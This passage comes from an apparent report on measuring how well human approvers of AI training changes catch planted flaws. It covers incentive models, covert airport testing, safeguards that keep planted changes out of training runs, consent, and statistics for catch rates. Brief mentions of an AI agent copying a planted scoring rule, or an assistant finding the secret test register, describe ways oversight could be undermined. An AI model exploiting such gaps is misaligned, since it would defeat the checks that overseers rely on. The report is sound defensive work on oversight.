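Approvers also have to believe that checking is worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that as an AI system's errors become rarer, an employer must pay more to keep people looking for them, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, some employers might rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

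Suppose a careful check takes $20 worth of an approver's time and attention and always reveals any flaw. The laboratory cannot see how carefully anyone reads, so it pays a bonus for every correct decision. If 10% of proposals are flawed, an approver who approves everything unread is right 90% of the time. Careful checking earns one extra bonus for every ten proposals, so the bonus must be at least $200 to cover the $20 spent on each check. If 1% are flawed, checking earns one extra bonus per hundred proposals, and the bonus must be at least $2,000. The laboratory has to pay it for every correct decision, including those that would have been correct without checking.

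| Share of proposals with a real flaw | Bonus needed per correct decision | Cost for 500 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $2,000 | $1 million |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | $10 million |

Paying only for the real flaws that approvers catch would keep the total down, but each prize would have to rise just as steeply. At 0.1%, an approver would check an average of 1,000 proposals for one chance at $20,000, and the laboratory would have to confirm each time that the flaw was real.

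Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of the result. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Any rule that depends only on accuracy and has to work at every error rate must still pay without limit as p approaches zero. But the minimum pay they derive for these rules grows much more slowly. For risk-neutral workers, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, which only triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

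Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for each one that a worker corrects, rather than auditing a random sample of ordinary decisions. Random audits do not help, because AI errors are as rare in the sample as elsewhere. If 1% of proposals are flawed, an approver who never reads anything will still pass 99% of the audits. In the example of 500 proposals, planting flaws in 4% of them and paying $500 for each one corrected makes careful checking worth $20 a proposal. The laboratory would pay at most $10,000 for the 20 planted flaws, however rare real flaws became.

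With only 5 seeded flaws among the 500 proposals, a $2,000 bonus gives the same incentive for the same $10,000 total. In the simplest version of Yin and colleagues' model, a worker's effort equals the seeding rate multiplied by the bonus, so an employer can plant fewer errors if it pays more for each. This would let a laboratory motivate approvers without making flaws much more common. However, people who dislike risk would value one chance at $2,000 less than four chances at $500.

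Planted errors therefore solve the payment problem in theory, if workers can't recognize them. Workers who recognize every planted error have no reason to check anything else, and those who recognize only some have a weaker incentive to check. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only with simulated workers whose effort followed the model, so their results don't show how people would respond. They also studied tasks in which workers supply a corrected answer, whereas approvers only object. A laboratory that paid approvers for catches would also need to deduct pay for false alarms on control proposals, or it would reward indiscriminate objections.

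Money is also only one reason to check carefully. Approvers may do so out of professional pride or fear of being blamed for a failure. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people's own motivation did too. Pride and fear of blame may keep approvers checking long after the payment model predicts they would stop.

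If approvers do lose the motivation to check, they may lose it suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose between doing a task themselves, delegating it to AI and checking the result, and delegating it without checking. In the model, very small differences in how well people can detect errors lead to sharply different choices. If approvers behave like this, a catch rate of 50% could come from a team in which half the members check everything and half check nothing. To detect this, testers would need enough seeded flaws to compare individuals.

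### Choosing between measurement and vigilance

To measure how well its approvers normally work, a laboratory should plant flaws rarely and unannounced, as Evans and colleagues did, and withhold the results until the test ends. If it wants to keep them alert, it should plant widely varied flaws often and immediately tell approvers what they caught or missed. Airports use threat image projection this way, although they also score screeners with it. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at those without it, though the airports may have differed in other ways. Screeners also said that the system made the work more engaging.

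One program can't fully serve both purposes because the features that keep approvers alert also change their score. If a laboratory plants flaws in a quarter of all proposals and its approvers catch 80% of them, that figure applies only while the program is running and only to the kinds of flaw it plants. A measurement program gives approvers too little practice to improve much. Telling them that flaws are common might not make up for this, since expectations from instructions affect search differently from expectations from experience, according to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*.

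A laboratory can first measure its approvers at a low seeding rate, then start planting flaws frequently and giving feedback. It would leave a few classes of flaw out of the frequent planting. Testers could occasionally plant a flaw from these classes, unannounced, to see whether approvers had become more careful in general or had only learned to spot the familiar flaws.

Choosing the low rate is harder for a laboratory than it was for the hospital. Evans and colleagues knew roughly how common cancer was, but a laboratory doesn't know how many of its real proposals are flawed. It can estimate a minimum by counting the training changes that engineers later reversed as mistakes. It could also compare periods with different seeding rates, such as 1% and 4%. If approvers caught a clearly larger share of the planted flaws at the higher rate, the planting would probably be changing their behavior.

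Both kinds of program take time from real work. If a careful review takes half an hour, the 20 seeded flaws and 20 controls in the example would take approvers 20 hours over three months. If only 1% of real proposals are flawed, testers would have to plant about 150 flaws to make a quarter of all proposals flawed. Reviewing those would take 75 hours, even without controls. Approvers might also slow down on the 460 real proposals. A 5% slowdown, about what Becker and colleagues observed on screens without a target, would add 12 hours. A 69% slowdown, as in Chen and Howe's letter experiment, would add about 160. The laboratory wants some of that extra care, but Anthropic already expects human review to become a bottleneck.

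A second approver could instead use the 75 hours to read about a third of the real proposals. Experiments have had mixed results on whether a second reader reduces the prevalence effect, since two people often miss the same rare target. But Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that frequent planting worked better than a second reader, and a second approver would at least spend the time on changes the laboratory might make.

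## Running the test in secret and withdrawing every flaw

A laboratory that wants to measure how its approvers normally work has to keep them from learning when a test is under way. It also has to withdraw every flaw it plants. Inspectors have run covert tests at US airports for more than twenty years, and their record shows how easily news of a test leaks and how slowly agencies can act on the results.

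### Covert tests at US airports

In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to take mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints overseen by the Transportation Security Administration, which is part of DHS. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), an ABC News report that cited officials briefed on the results. One investigator set off an alarm, but the screeners who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

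DHS classified the official results as Secret, so its inspector general, John Roth, could discuss them with the Senate only in general terms. In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) called them "troubling and disappointing" and blamed both technology and human error. The 67 misses therefore measure the performance of the whole checkpoint, including the scanners and their software. A laboratory that planted flaws before its automated checks would likewise measure its whole review process, including those checks.

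A high miss rate can also mean that the testers were unusually good. In 2013, TSA's administrator described the agency's own red team (a group that plays the attacker) as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. But according to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*, Roth told Congress that the 2015 investigators had no specialized background or training.

DHS began making changes before the audit was final. By June 2016 it had listed 22 major corrective actions, and Roth was satisfied with the response although 21 were still open. TSA also opened a training academy. After another round of tests in 2017, Kerley and Cook (2017) reported in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* that a source familiar with the classified results said the failure rate was more than half. Asked whether it was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark," but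 considered this an improvement. The official summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), confirms weaknesses but gives no rate. Without the number of attempts or a description of the hidden items, outsiders can't tell whether screening improved or the tests got easier.

The public has learned even less from later rounds. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) lists weaknesses in staff performance, procedures and equipment, again without figures. In 2025, DHS began letting passengers keep their shoes on. Later that year, investigators found that TSA's scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*.

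DHS then restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Nearly five months after the final report, TSA had not formally responded. DHS and TSA dispute this account. They say they have carried out every recommendation and cite more than 1,000 red-team tests in defense of the shoe policy, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*.

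None of this shows how well TSA screens passengers today. Aviation professor Jeffrey Price says in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026) that technology and procedures have changed since the older audits, and he calls for more recent testing.

### When colleagues test colleagues

TSA also tests itself, and for years local staff ran many of those tests at their own airports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in 2016. TSA had hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had when local staff tested them. TSA concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. One reason was that screeners could recognize the testers. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding people the screeners wouldn't recognize to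 play passengers. Zenko adds that testers in the same profession as the people they test may want them to succeed, and sometimes tip them off.

TSA responded by having headquarters staff run some of the same tests as the local teams. For GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), auditors calculated detection rates, which remain classified, from about 15,600 tests by the two groups. In all three six-month periods they examined, checkpoint screeners detected a smaller share of threats when headquarters ran the test, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for reliable results. For checked baggage the gap stayed within the limit, perhaps because those screeners don't see who brought the bag.

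The auditors also watched 22 of these tests. Screeners passed every local test the auditors saw but failed many headquarters ones. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said staff often recognized a test because the testers always used the same bag. Differences in secrecy may not explain the whole gap, because about 80 local teams bought some of their own materials, and their bags may have been easier to judge.

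Some of TSA's internal tests produced worse results. Roth said that the agency's own testing had shown failures similar to those his office found in 2015, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. TSA ran more than one program, so the local teams' results could still have been inflated.

Outside testers can be exposed too. In a case the inspector general reported in 2009, TSA sent its field staff a message describing undercover testers' methods and appearance, according to Defense Daily. The investigators had visited three airports and planned to visit 11 more. A senior official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes, but at least four TSA officials at airports still awaiting a test had received it. TSA's administrator blamed airport police for spreading the news, and pointed out that the tests concerned security systems run by airports,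 not by TSA.

A research team would find it even harder to keep such a secret. A handful of approvers may share an office and a chat channel, and if one of them asked there whether a reward change was a test, the rest would be alerted. TSA's specialist testing office tells an airport's security director about a test only just before it starts. It tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because it has no reliable way to stop the news from spreading. Testers at a laboratory have only one team to test and cannot leave, but they can spread the flaws over several months at irregular intervals and give each approver different ones. Afterwards they should ask when each approver first suspected a test, and compare the catch rates before and after that date.

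### How much people change when they know

Medical laboratories routinely analyze prepared samples to prove their competence. In declared tests they know which samples these are, while in blind tests the samples are submitted as if they came from patients. In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the US Centers for Disease Control reported blind tests in which methadone clinics sent prepared samples to 13 laboratories that screened urine for them. Individual laboratories missed from 11% to 94% of the samples containing barbiturates and from 5% to 100% of those containing morphine. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories take greater care with samples they know to be tests.

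Those ranges show how poor routine work could be, but they don't isolate the effect of knowing that one is being tested. Srigley and colleagues (2014) made a more direct comparison, using electronic counters on soap and sanitizer dispensers in a hospital where auditors openly observed hand hygiene. Dispensers the auditors could see were used 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 for those out of sight at the same time. Cleaning one's hands takes less thought than judging a reward function, and an approver who tries harder may still miss the problem. But opening the code as well as the summary takes no skill, and approvers may do it more often when they think someone is watching.

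Blind tests are also practical in skilled work. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a separate quality division prepares mock evidence and submits it as ordinary casework (Hundl et al., 2020). Between 2015 and 2018 it submitted 973 samples in fields such as toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. The analysts completed 901 and identified only 51 as tests. The division first studied how real evidence reached each department so that the planted cases would arrive the same way.

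### Who should run the test

The approving team knows its own work best and could write the most realistic flaws, so it should contribute old mistakes and help judge whether a flaw is fair. It should not run the test, because its members would recognize the flaws they wrote and its manager would have a reason to prefer a high score. TSA's local teams found higher detection rates than headquarters did, but TSA still reported the local rates to the White House budget office as a measure of screeners' performance.

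An internal audit group is a better choice if it reports to someone other than the head of the team under test. It can see real proposals and has the access needed to plant flawed ones and remove them. But it works for the company, which can decide not to publish an embarrassing result. An outside organization is freer to publish, but it may lack the technical access and knowledge of the team's conventions needed to plant a convincing flaw.

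Two recent arrangements put outsiders inside AI laboratories. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from the evaluator METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

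A month later, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

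OpenAI's new AI safety program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program falls short of Altman's pledge.

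These organizations have agreed to assess models, safeguards and risk management. They have not announced seeded-flaw tests of human approvers, though people in their position could take part in one. Time would limit how many flaws a test could include. At the earlier example's pace of 20 flaws in three months, a six-week visit would cover about 9 and a four-month visit about 27. Access would also be a constraint, because permission to read internal documents does not allow an evaluator to put a proposal into the review queue.

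A laboratory could therefore have its audit group write and plant the flaws, while an outside evaluator approves the plan, keeps the sealed record, scores the comments and publishes the catch rate. The evaluator should settle in advance what the laboratory may redact. A catch rate reveals very little, but the text of a flawed proposal might show how the laboratory trains its models.

### Retrieving what the testers plant

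In January 2010, Slovak police hid explosives in the luggage of unsuspecting passengers at Poprad-Tatry airport to test sniffer dogs. A dog found the material, but a distracted officer left about 90 grams of RDX in one man's bag, and the man flew home to Dublin with it. Three days later, after a warning from Slovakia, Irish police searched his apartment, cleared nearby buildings and briefly detained him. Slovakia's interior minister apologized.

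The dog's response would have counted as a catch, but the test went wrong afterwards because one busy person had to remember to retrieve the explosive. A laboratory that planted flawed training changes would run the same risk if it relied on a tester to cancel each one by hand.

The first step is to decide who needs to know about the test. Telling too many people makes a leak likely, but at least two people must be able to stop the test at any hour.

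| Person | What they know during the test |
|---|---|
| Approvers and their managers | That tests take place, but not when or which proposals |
| Flaw writers | The proposals they wrote, but not who will review them |
| Test lead and deputy | Everything |
| Engineer responsible for the training system | How to recognize and block every planted change |
| Security duty officer | How to find out within minutes whether a proposal is planted |
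| Outside evaluator | The sealed record and the scoring rules |

#### The sealed register

The test lead then writes a register of every planned flaw and control. Each entry identifies the exact version of the proposal, describes the flaw and its difficulty, lists the comments that will count as a catch, and names the person who will withdraw it. It also states the grounds for excluding an item, such as an approver being on leave. TSA's specialist testers also have to write their exclusion rules before they start, so that nobody can choose exclusions to get a preferred result.

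Without such a record, testers could improve a disappointing score after seeing it. If approvers caught 14 of 20 flaws, the catch rate would be 70%. Dropping four of the six misses as "unrealistic" would raise it to 88%.

The lead can keep the register secret during the test and still prove afterward that it hasn't changed. Before the test, the lead uses a program to compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file, and sends it to the outside evaluator. Changing even one letter of the register would produce a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the register from the hash. At the end, the lead hands over the register, and the evaluator recomputes the hash and checks that the two match. If the evaluator is to help in an emergency, they will need the register itself from the start.

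The laboratory's AI systems should also have no access to the register. Approvers may ask an AI assistant to gather background on a proposal, and an assistant that can search internal files might find the answer there.

#### The technical block

The safest way to plant a flaw is to keep it out of the shared code. For example, the approver could see the proposal from earlier in this report, which scores each repair only on the tests that finish, on the usual review page. The page would draw on an isolated copy of the code, and clicking "approve" would save the decision and show the normal confirmation without merging anything.

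The program that starts training runs should contain a second block, which compares each run's code with the list of planted changes and prevents the run from starting if it finds a match. A single block isn't enough because people and AI agents copy code. An agent that could read approved proposals might reuse the new scoring rule in another change, with different names and spacing, and a search for identical files would miss it. The testers should hide the planted proposal from everyone except its reviewers, and have the second block look for the scoring rule as well as for exact copies.

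Before planting anything harmful, the testers should send a harmless dummy change through the process and confirm that each block stops it when the other is switched off. If either block later fails, they should withdraw all planted proposals until an engineer repairs it. If a flaw reaches a model, the laboratory should stop the run, restore a saved version from before the change, and report the incident as it would any other training error.

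#### Withdrawal and debriefing

As soon as the last required approver decides, the system should save the decision and comments, then withdraw the proposal. It must do this after a rejection as well, or an AI agent might try to fix the flaw in response to the comments and resubmit the change. If an approver leaves a proposal unopened, the testers should withdraw it on a date set in the register and record it as undecided, not as a miss.

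The testers can withdraw a planted change immediately without giving the approver feedback right away. A measurement program holds its results back until the end, so the page might say only that the proposer had withdrawn the change. That message is a second deception, and it should end with the test. Within a few days of the last decision, the testers should tell every approver which proposals they had planted and confirm that all of them are gone.

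The debriefing should also establish why people missed a flaw, because an approver who never saw the code needs a different remedy from one who read it and misjudged its effect. TSA's testers hold a review with the screeners after most tests and attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill, or not giving a procedure enough importance. But GAO found that headquarters testers often chose one of these causes by default once they had ruled out the other two. Testers at a laboratory could avoid this by first asking approvers to describe what they opened, what they looked for and what reassured them.

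Somebody must then act on the answers. TSA's specialist testers had submitted nine weaknesses to an agency-wide process for fixing them, and by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none. It sometimes took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. According to GAO's 2016 report *Aviation Security*, TSA also neither required local managers to carry out recommendations from its covert tests nor tracked whether they did. Before a test begins, a laboratory should decide who will receive the results, who will fix each class of problem, and by when. The people responsible for the fix must receive the results, which TSA's leaders did not in 2025.

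GAO also criticized how one TSA office chose what to test. TSA's 2016 risk assessment contained 20 attack scenarios involving the lanes that give trusted passengers lighter screening, but only one of the office's 30 test scenarios for the following year used such a lane. AI laboratories may likewise give only a quick review to changes that come from a trusted team or look routine. Testers should plant some flaws in those changes too.

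#### The stop rule

Some emergencies should end the test at once. If engineers are racing to repair a failing training run or suspect that an intruder has entered the system, an approver should not spend half an hour on an artificial proposal. People investigating an intrusion might also mistake a planted flaw for the intruder's work. In the inspector general's 2009 case, airport security directors noticed and reported undercover activity, and their reports led to the message that exposed the testers.

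The security duty officer should therefore have authority to stop the test without asking the test lead. One command would withdraw every planted proposal still awaiting a decision and give the investigators a list of all those planted so far. Anyone who believes that a proposal is a deliberate attack should also be able to call the duty officer, ask whether it is a test, and get a truthful answer. If it is a test, the testers can still count it as a catch if the caller has identified the defect. They should record calls about real proposals too, because an approver who called about every proposal could use the answers to find the tests.

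### Consent and consequences

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested the volunteers who maintain Linux. Using false names and without asking the maintainers for consent, they emailed small code changes that appeared to fix one bug but could introduce another. They said they planned to reveal each defect after a maintainer approved the change and before anyone merged it. They did not apply to the university's ethics board beforehand, and the board ruled only after they had sent the changes that the study was not human-subjects research.

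The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later counted five such changes and concluded that maintainers had rejected or ignored every invalid one. Reviewers did well by that measure, but when another researcher at the university sent in a batch of poor-quality changes in April 2021, a senior maintainer suspected a further experiment and banned the university from contributing. Volunteers then reviewed 435 of its past contributions and found that the great majority were sound. Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper.

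A study of five small changes made maintainers doubt hundreds of honest ones. The same could happen at a laboratory if approvers discovered an unannounced test. They might suspect that every odd proposal was another test, or stop trusting the audit group when it asked for help. Approvers would also find it harder to object, because an employer has power over its staff that the researchers did not have over the maintainers.

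One compromise is to ask approvers to consent to the program but keep the timing secret. At the start of the year, the laboratory could tell them that they will receive some planted proposals, what data the testers will keep, who will see individual results, and that nothing planted can reach a model. Airport screeners tested with threat image projection already know that artificial weapons will appear, but not when. Testers should also submit planted proposals from an AI agent's account, or get permission from anyone whose name they use.

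A drawback of advance notice is that approvers may take more care for a while after hearing about the program. Houston's results suggest that knowing about a program does not make its items easy to find, but they don't show whether the analysts worked more carefully. A laboratory could wait several weeks after the announcement before planting any flaws, and choose the starting date at random. If the catch rate then fell steadily over several months, the early figures were probably too high.

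If participation were voluntary, the least careful approvers might opt out, and the laboratory would measure only the others. It could require everyone with approval authority to participate, provided that people know this when they accept the role and can leave it without harm to their careers.

Approvers will be more willing to accept secret tests if a miss does not lead to punishment. US law is stricter with airport screeners, who must complete remedial training after failing a covert test before they can perform that function again. This rule serves safety, but it also gives colleagues a reason to warn one another about tests. Approvers who feared a penalty might reject anything unusual, which would raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

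Penalties based on a few flaws would also be unfair. If five approvers split the 20 seeded flaws in the example evenly, each would see four. Someone who normally catches 70% would still miss at least two of the four about 35% of the time, assuming the flaws were equally hard. The laboratory should therefore judge the review process by the team's results and use each person's results only for private feedback.

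Even in blame-free testing, some results must have consequences. An approver who repeatedly misses serious flaws in their own field, over enough tests to rule out bad luck, should not continue to approve such changes alone. The laboratory could add a second approver, reduce the person's caseload or move them to work they know better. It can reserve discipline for people who sabotage the test, for example by warning colleagues or searching for the register.

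## Calculating catch rates and sample sizes

At the pace of the earlier example, approvers review 2,000 proposals a year. Suppose the laboratory plants 40 flaws among them, a seeding rate of 2%, along with 40 controls. If the approvers catch 30 of the flaws, the catch rate is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%.

Another 40 flaws of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score. A confidence interval shows how far the score might be from the approvers' underlying catch rate, which is the share they would catch if the test continued indefinitely under the same conditions. For 30 catches out of 40, the exact 95% interval runs from about 59% to 87%. If the underlying rate were 59%, approvers would catch 30 or more of the 40 flaws only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 87%, they would catch 30 or fewer about as rarely. The laboratory can therefore say that its approvers probably catch more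 than half of such flaws, but it can't tell whether they miss one in eight or two in five.

| Flaws planted | Flaws caught | Exact 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 19% to 99% |
| 20 | 15 | 51% to 91% |
| 40 | 30 | 59% to 87% |
| 100 | 75 | 65% to 83% |
| 400 | 300 | 70% to 79% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many flaws. A laboratory with 2,000 proposals a year would have to plant a flaw in every fifth one to reach 400 flaws. This would probably make approvers more alert than usual because of the prevalence effect.

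Detecting improvement takes even more data. If the approvers caught 34 of 40 flaws the following year, their score would rise from 75% to 85%, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Testers would need about 250 flaws in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 75% to 85%.

### Deciding what counts as a catch

To calculate a catch rate, testers must count each flaw as caught or missed, but approvers' comments are often unclear. Suppose the approvers identified 30 of the 40 flaws, a catch rate of 75%. Of the other 10, they approved 5 without objection, rejected 3 for defects that did not exist, and sent 2 back with a vague worry. They therefore kept 35 of the 40 flaws, or 88%, out of the training system. Testers should publish this figure separately from the catch rate because it includes flaws that the approvers stopped partly by luck.

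| Approver's response to a seeded flaw | Score |
|---|---|
| Rejects the proposal and describes the planted defect or its effect | Catch |
| Describes the planted defect but approves anyway | Catch, reported separately because the flaw would have gone through |
| Rejects the proposal for an unrelated reason or a defect that does not exist | Miss |
| Raises a concern that points toward the defect without identifying it | Suspicion, left out of the main catch rate's numerator |
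| Asks for more information | No score until the approver decides, unless the question itself identifies the defect |

Half points for suspicions would hide how often approvers were vague, and the exact interval applies only to yes-or-no counts. Testers can instead calculate the rate twice, counting suspicions first as misses (30 of 40, or 75%) and then as catches (32 of 40, or 80%). If the two rates lead to different conclusions, the scoring rule was too loose.

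When an approver asks for more information, the testers should reply, as a real proposer would. They should write truthful answers in advance to the questions they expect, then score the decision the approver makes after the reply. An approver who asks "did you compare the files after reformatting them?" about the leaked test data has already found the flaw, but one who asks for "more detail on the data" has not, and may approve the proposal after a routine answer.

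Sometimes an approver rejects a planted proposal because of a second defect that the testers introduced by accident. The approver may have stopped reading after finding it. Scoring this as a miss would be unfair, so the register should list such cases in advance as grounds for exclusion.

Testers should also check why an approver rejected a control. A rejection because the team is short of staff is not a false alarm. If the approver alleges a defect and experts confirm it, the testers should remove the proposal from the calculation, because it was never a valid control.

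*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule in a planted-error test of AI reviewers. It counted a "right-reason hit" only when the reviewer named the requirement that the flawed recommendation violated, and 98% of the rejections of flawed work met that standard. The errors were simple, and the evidence against them was always on screen. Human approvers who have to work out how a model might exploit a new reward rule will probably give far more ambiguous answers.

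### How many catches support a low miss rate

A laboratory might want to claim that its approvers miss fewer than 5% of flaws like the planted ones. The smallest test that can support this claim is one in which approvers catch every flaw. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching *n* flaws in a row would be 0.95^*n*, which is 5.1% for 58 flaws and 4.8% for 59. Approvers must therefore catch at least 59 in a row to support a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

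Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general formula. They were writing about small clinical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm, and they wanted to discourage doctors from concluding that the treatment was safe. When testers see no misses in *n* attempts, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

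A perfect score on the laboratory's 40 flaws would therefore support only the claim that the miss rate is below 7.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of flaws gives a quick approximation, 7.5%. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

One miss raises the number of flaws required from 59 to 93, and two misses raise it to 124. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, approvers would have to catch 299 in a row. Good approvers will often fail such tests. A team that misses 3% of flaws meets the 5% standard but has only a 17% chance of catching 59 in a row. Testers should set the number of flaws before they start, because a laboratory that searched several years of records for 59 catches in a row would eventually find them even if its approvers missed more than 5% of flaws.

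### Separating ability from strictness

A team can raise its catch rate by getting better at telling flawed proposals from sound ones, or by objecting more readily to all proposals. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two causes. Engineers and psychologists developed it to study how observers pick out faint signals.

In the theory, each proposal gives the approver some amount of suspicion. Flawed proposals cause more on average, but both kinds vary, and some sound proposals look worse than some flawed ones. The approver objects whenever the suspicion passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed and sound proposals, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

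d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(30%) is −0.52. A d′ of zero means approvers object to flawed and sound proposals equally often. A higher c means they need more evidence before they object.

Suppose the approvers who caught 75% of the flaws also raised false alarms on 12 of the 40 controls, or 30%. Suppose a second team, given the same proposals, caught 50% of the flaws but raised false alarms on 4 controls, or 10%.

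| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict team | 75% | 30% | 1.20 | −0.08 |
| Lenient team | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |

The two teams are about equally good at telling flawed proposals from sound ones. With 40 flaws and 40 controls, each d′ has a margin of error of at least ±0.6, so the difference of 0.08 could easily be chance. A manager who saw only the catch rates might send the lenient team for training, when it may only need encouragement to object on weaker evidence.

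The laboratory's choice of team should depend on how common real flaws are and how much harm they do. If 20 of every 1,000 real proposals are flawed, and the teams perform as they did in the test, the strict team stops 15 flaws and the lenient team 10. But the strict team also blocks 294 sound proposals, compared with 98, so it raises about 39 extra false alarms for each extra flaw it stops. If 200 of the 1,000 are flawed, that ratio falls to about 3. A laboratory might accept 39 false alarms to keep one serious flaw out of a large training run, but probably not to catch a wasteful setting that an engineer could reverse the next day.

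Chen and colleagues found a clear case in which reviewers became stricter but appeared to become less able. Five AI models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. As the recommending assistant's account of its own checking grew longer and more rigorous-sounding, the reviewers' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. They still caught nearly every error, and d′ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.68, but they wrongly rejected 60% of the correct recommendations, up from 39%. The researchers calculated that, with half of the recommendations flawed, the stricter reviewing would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. People may respond differently to a detailed account, since automation bias could make them more trusting.

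The formula for d′ doesn't give a finite value for a perfect score because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of flaws before dividing, and does the same for false alarms and controls. With this correction, an approver who catches all 4 flaws and approves all 4 controls gets a d′ of 2.56, while a team that does the same with 40 of each gets 4.50. These scores differ only because of sample size, so testers should not use them to rank people who have seen different numbers of flaws.

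The right-reason rule can also lower d′, because a catch has to name the planted defect while a false alarm can allege any defect. Testers could calculate a second d′ that counts every rejection alleging a defect, whether the proposal was flawed or clean. For the strict team, this would count the 3 flawed proposals it rejected for nonexistent defects and raise d′ from 1.20 to 1.46. The catch rate should still exclude those 3 rejections, since they were lucky.

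Testers can learn more from each decision by asking approvers how sure they are. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, had 801 people judge pairs of faces, most of which showed two different people whom commercial software had mistaken for one. People answered on a seven-point scale with "I am not sure" in the middle. The researchers could then calculate hits and false alarms at six levels of strictness instead of one by moving the dividing line between "same" and "different" along the scale. A laboratory could use a similar scale to estimate how many more flaws its approvers would stop if they rejected every proposal they were unsure about.

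Edakoth and colleagues also found that people caught fewer of the software's errors when its matching threshold was stricter, because the pairs that still got through looked more alike. The same could happen to approvers when a laboratory improves its automated checks. If testers plant only flaws that could pass those checks, the flaws will get harder to spot as the checks improve, and the catch rate may fall even if the approvers are as good as before.

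### Estimating the real flaws that remain

Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed in the early 1970s that programmers could plant errors in a program to estimate how many real ones it still contained. A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, traces the idea to Mills's internal memoranda and compares it with how biologists count fish. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has tags.

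Suppose that during the year the approvers also reject 15 real proposals for defects that experts later confirm. They caught 30 of the 40 planted flaws. If they catch the same share of real ones, the 15 are three quarters of the total:

15 × 40/30 = 20 real flaws

An estimated 5 real flaws therefore got past the approvers. The estimate also suggests that about 1% of the laboratory's real proposals are flawed (20 out of 1,920). The laboratory would struggle to obtain this figure without the seeded-flaw test.

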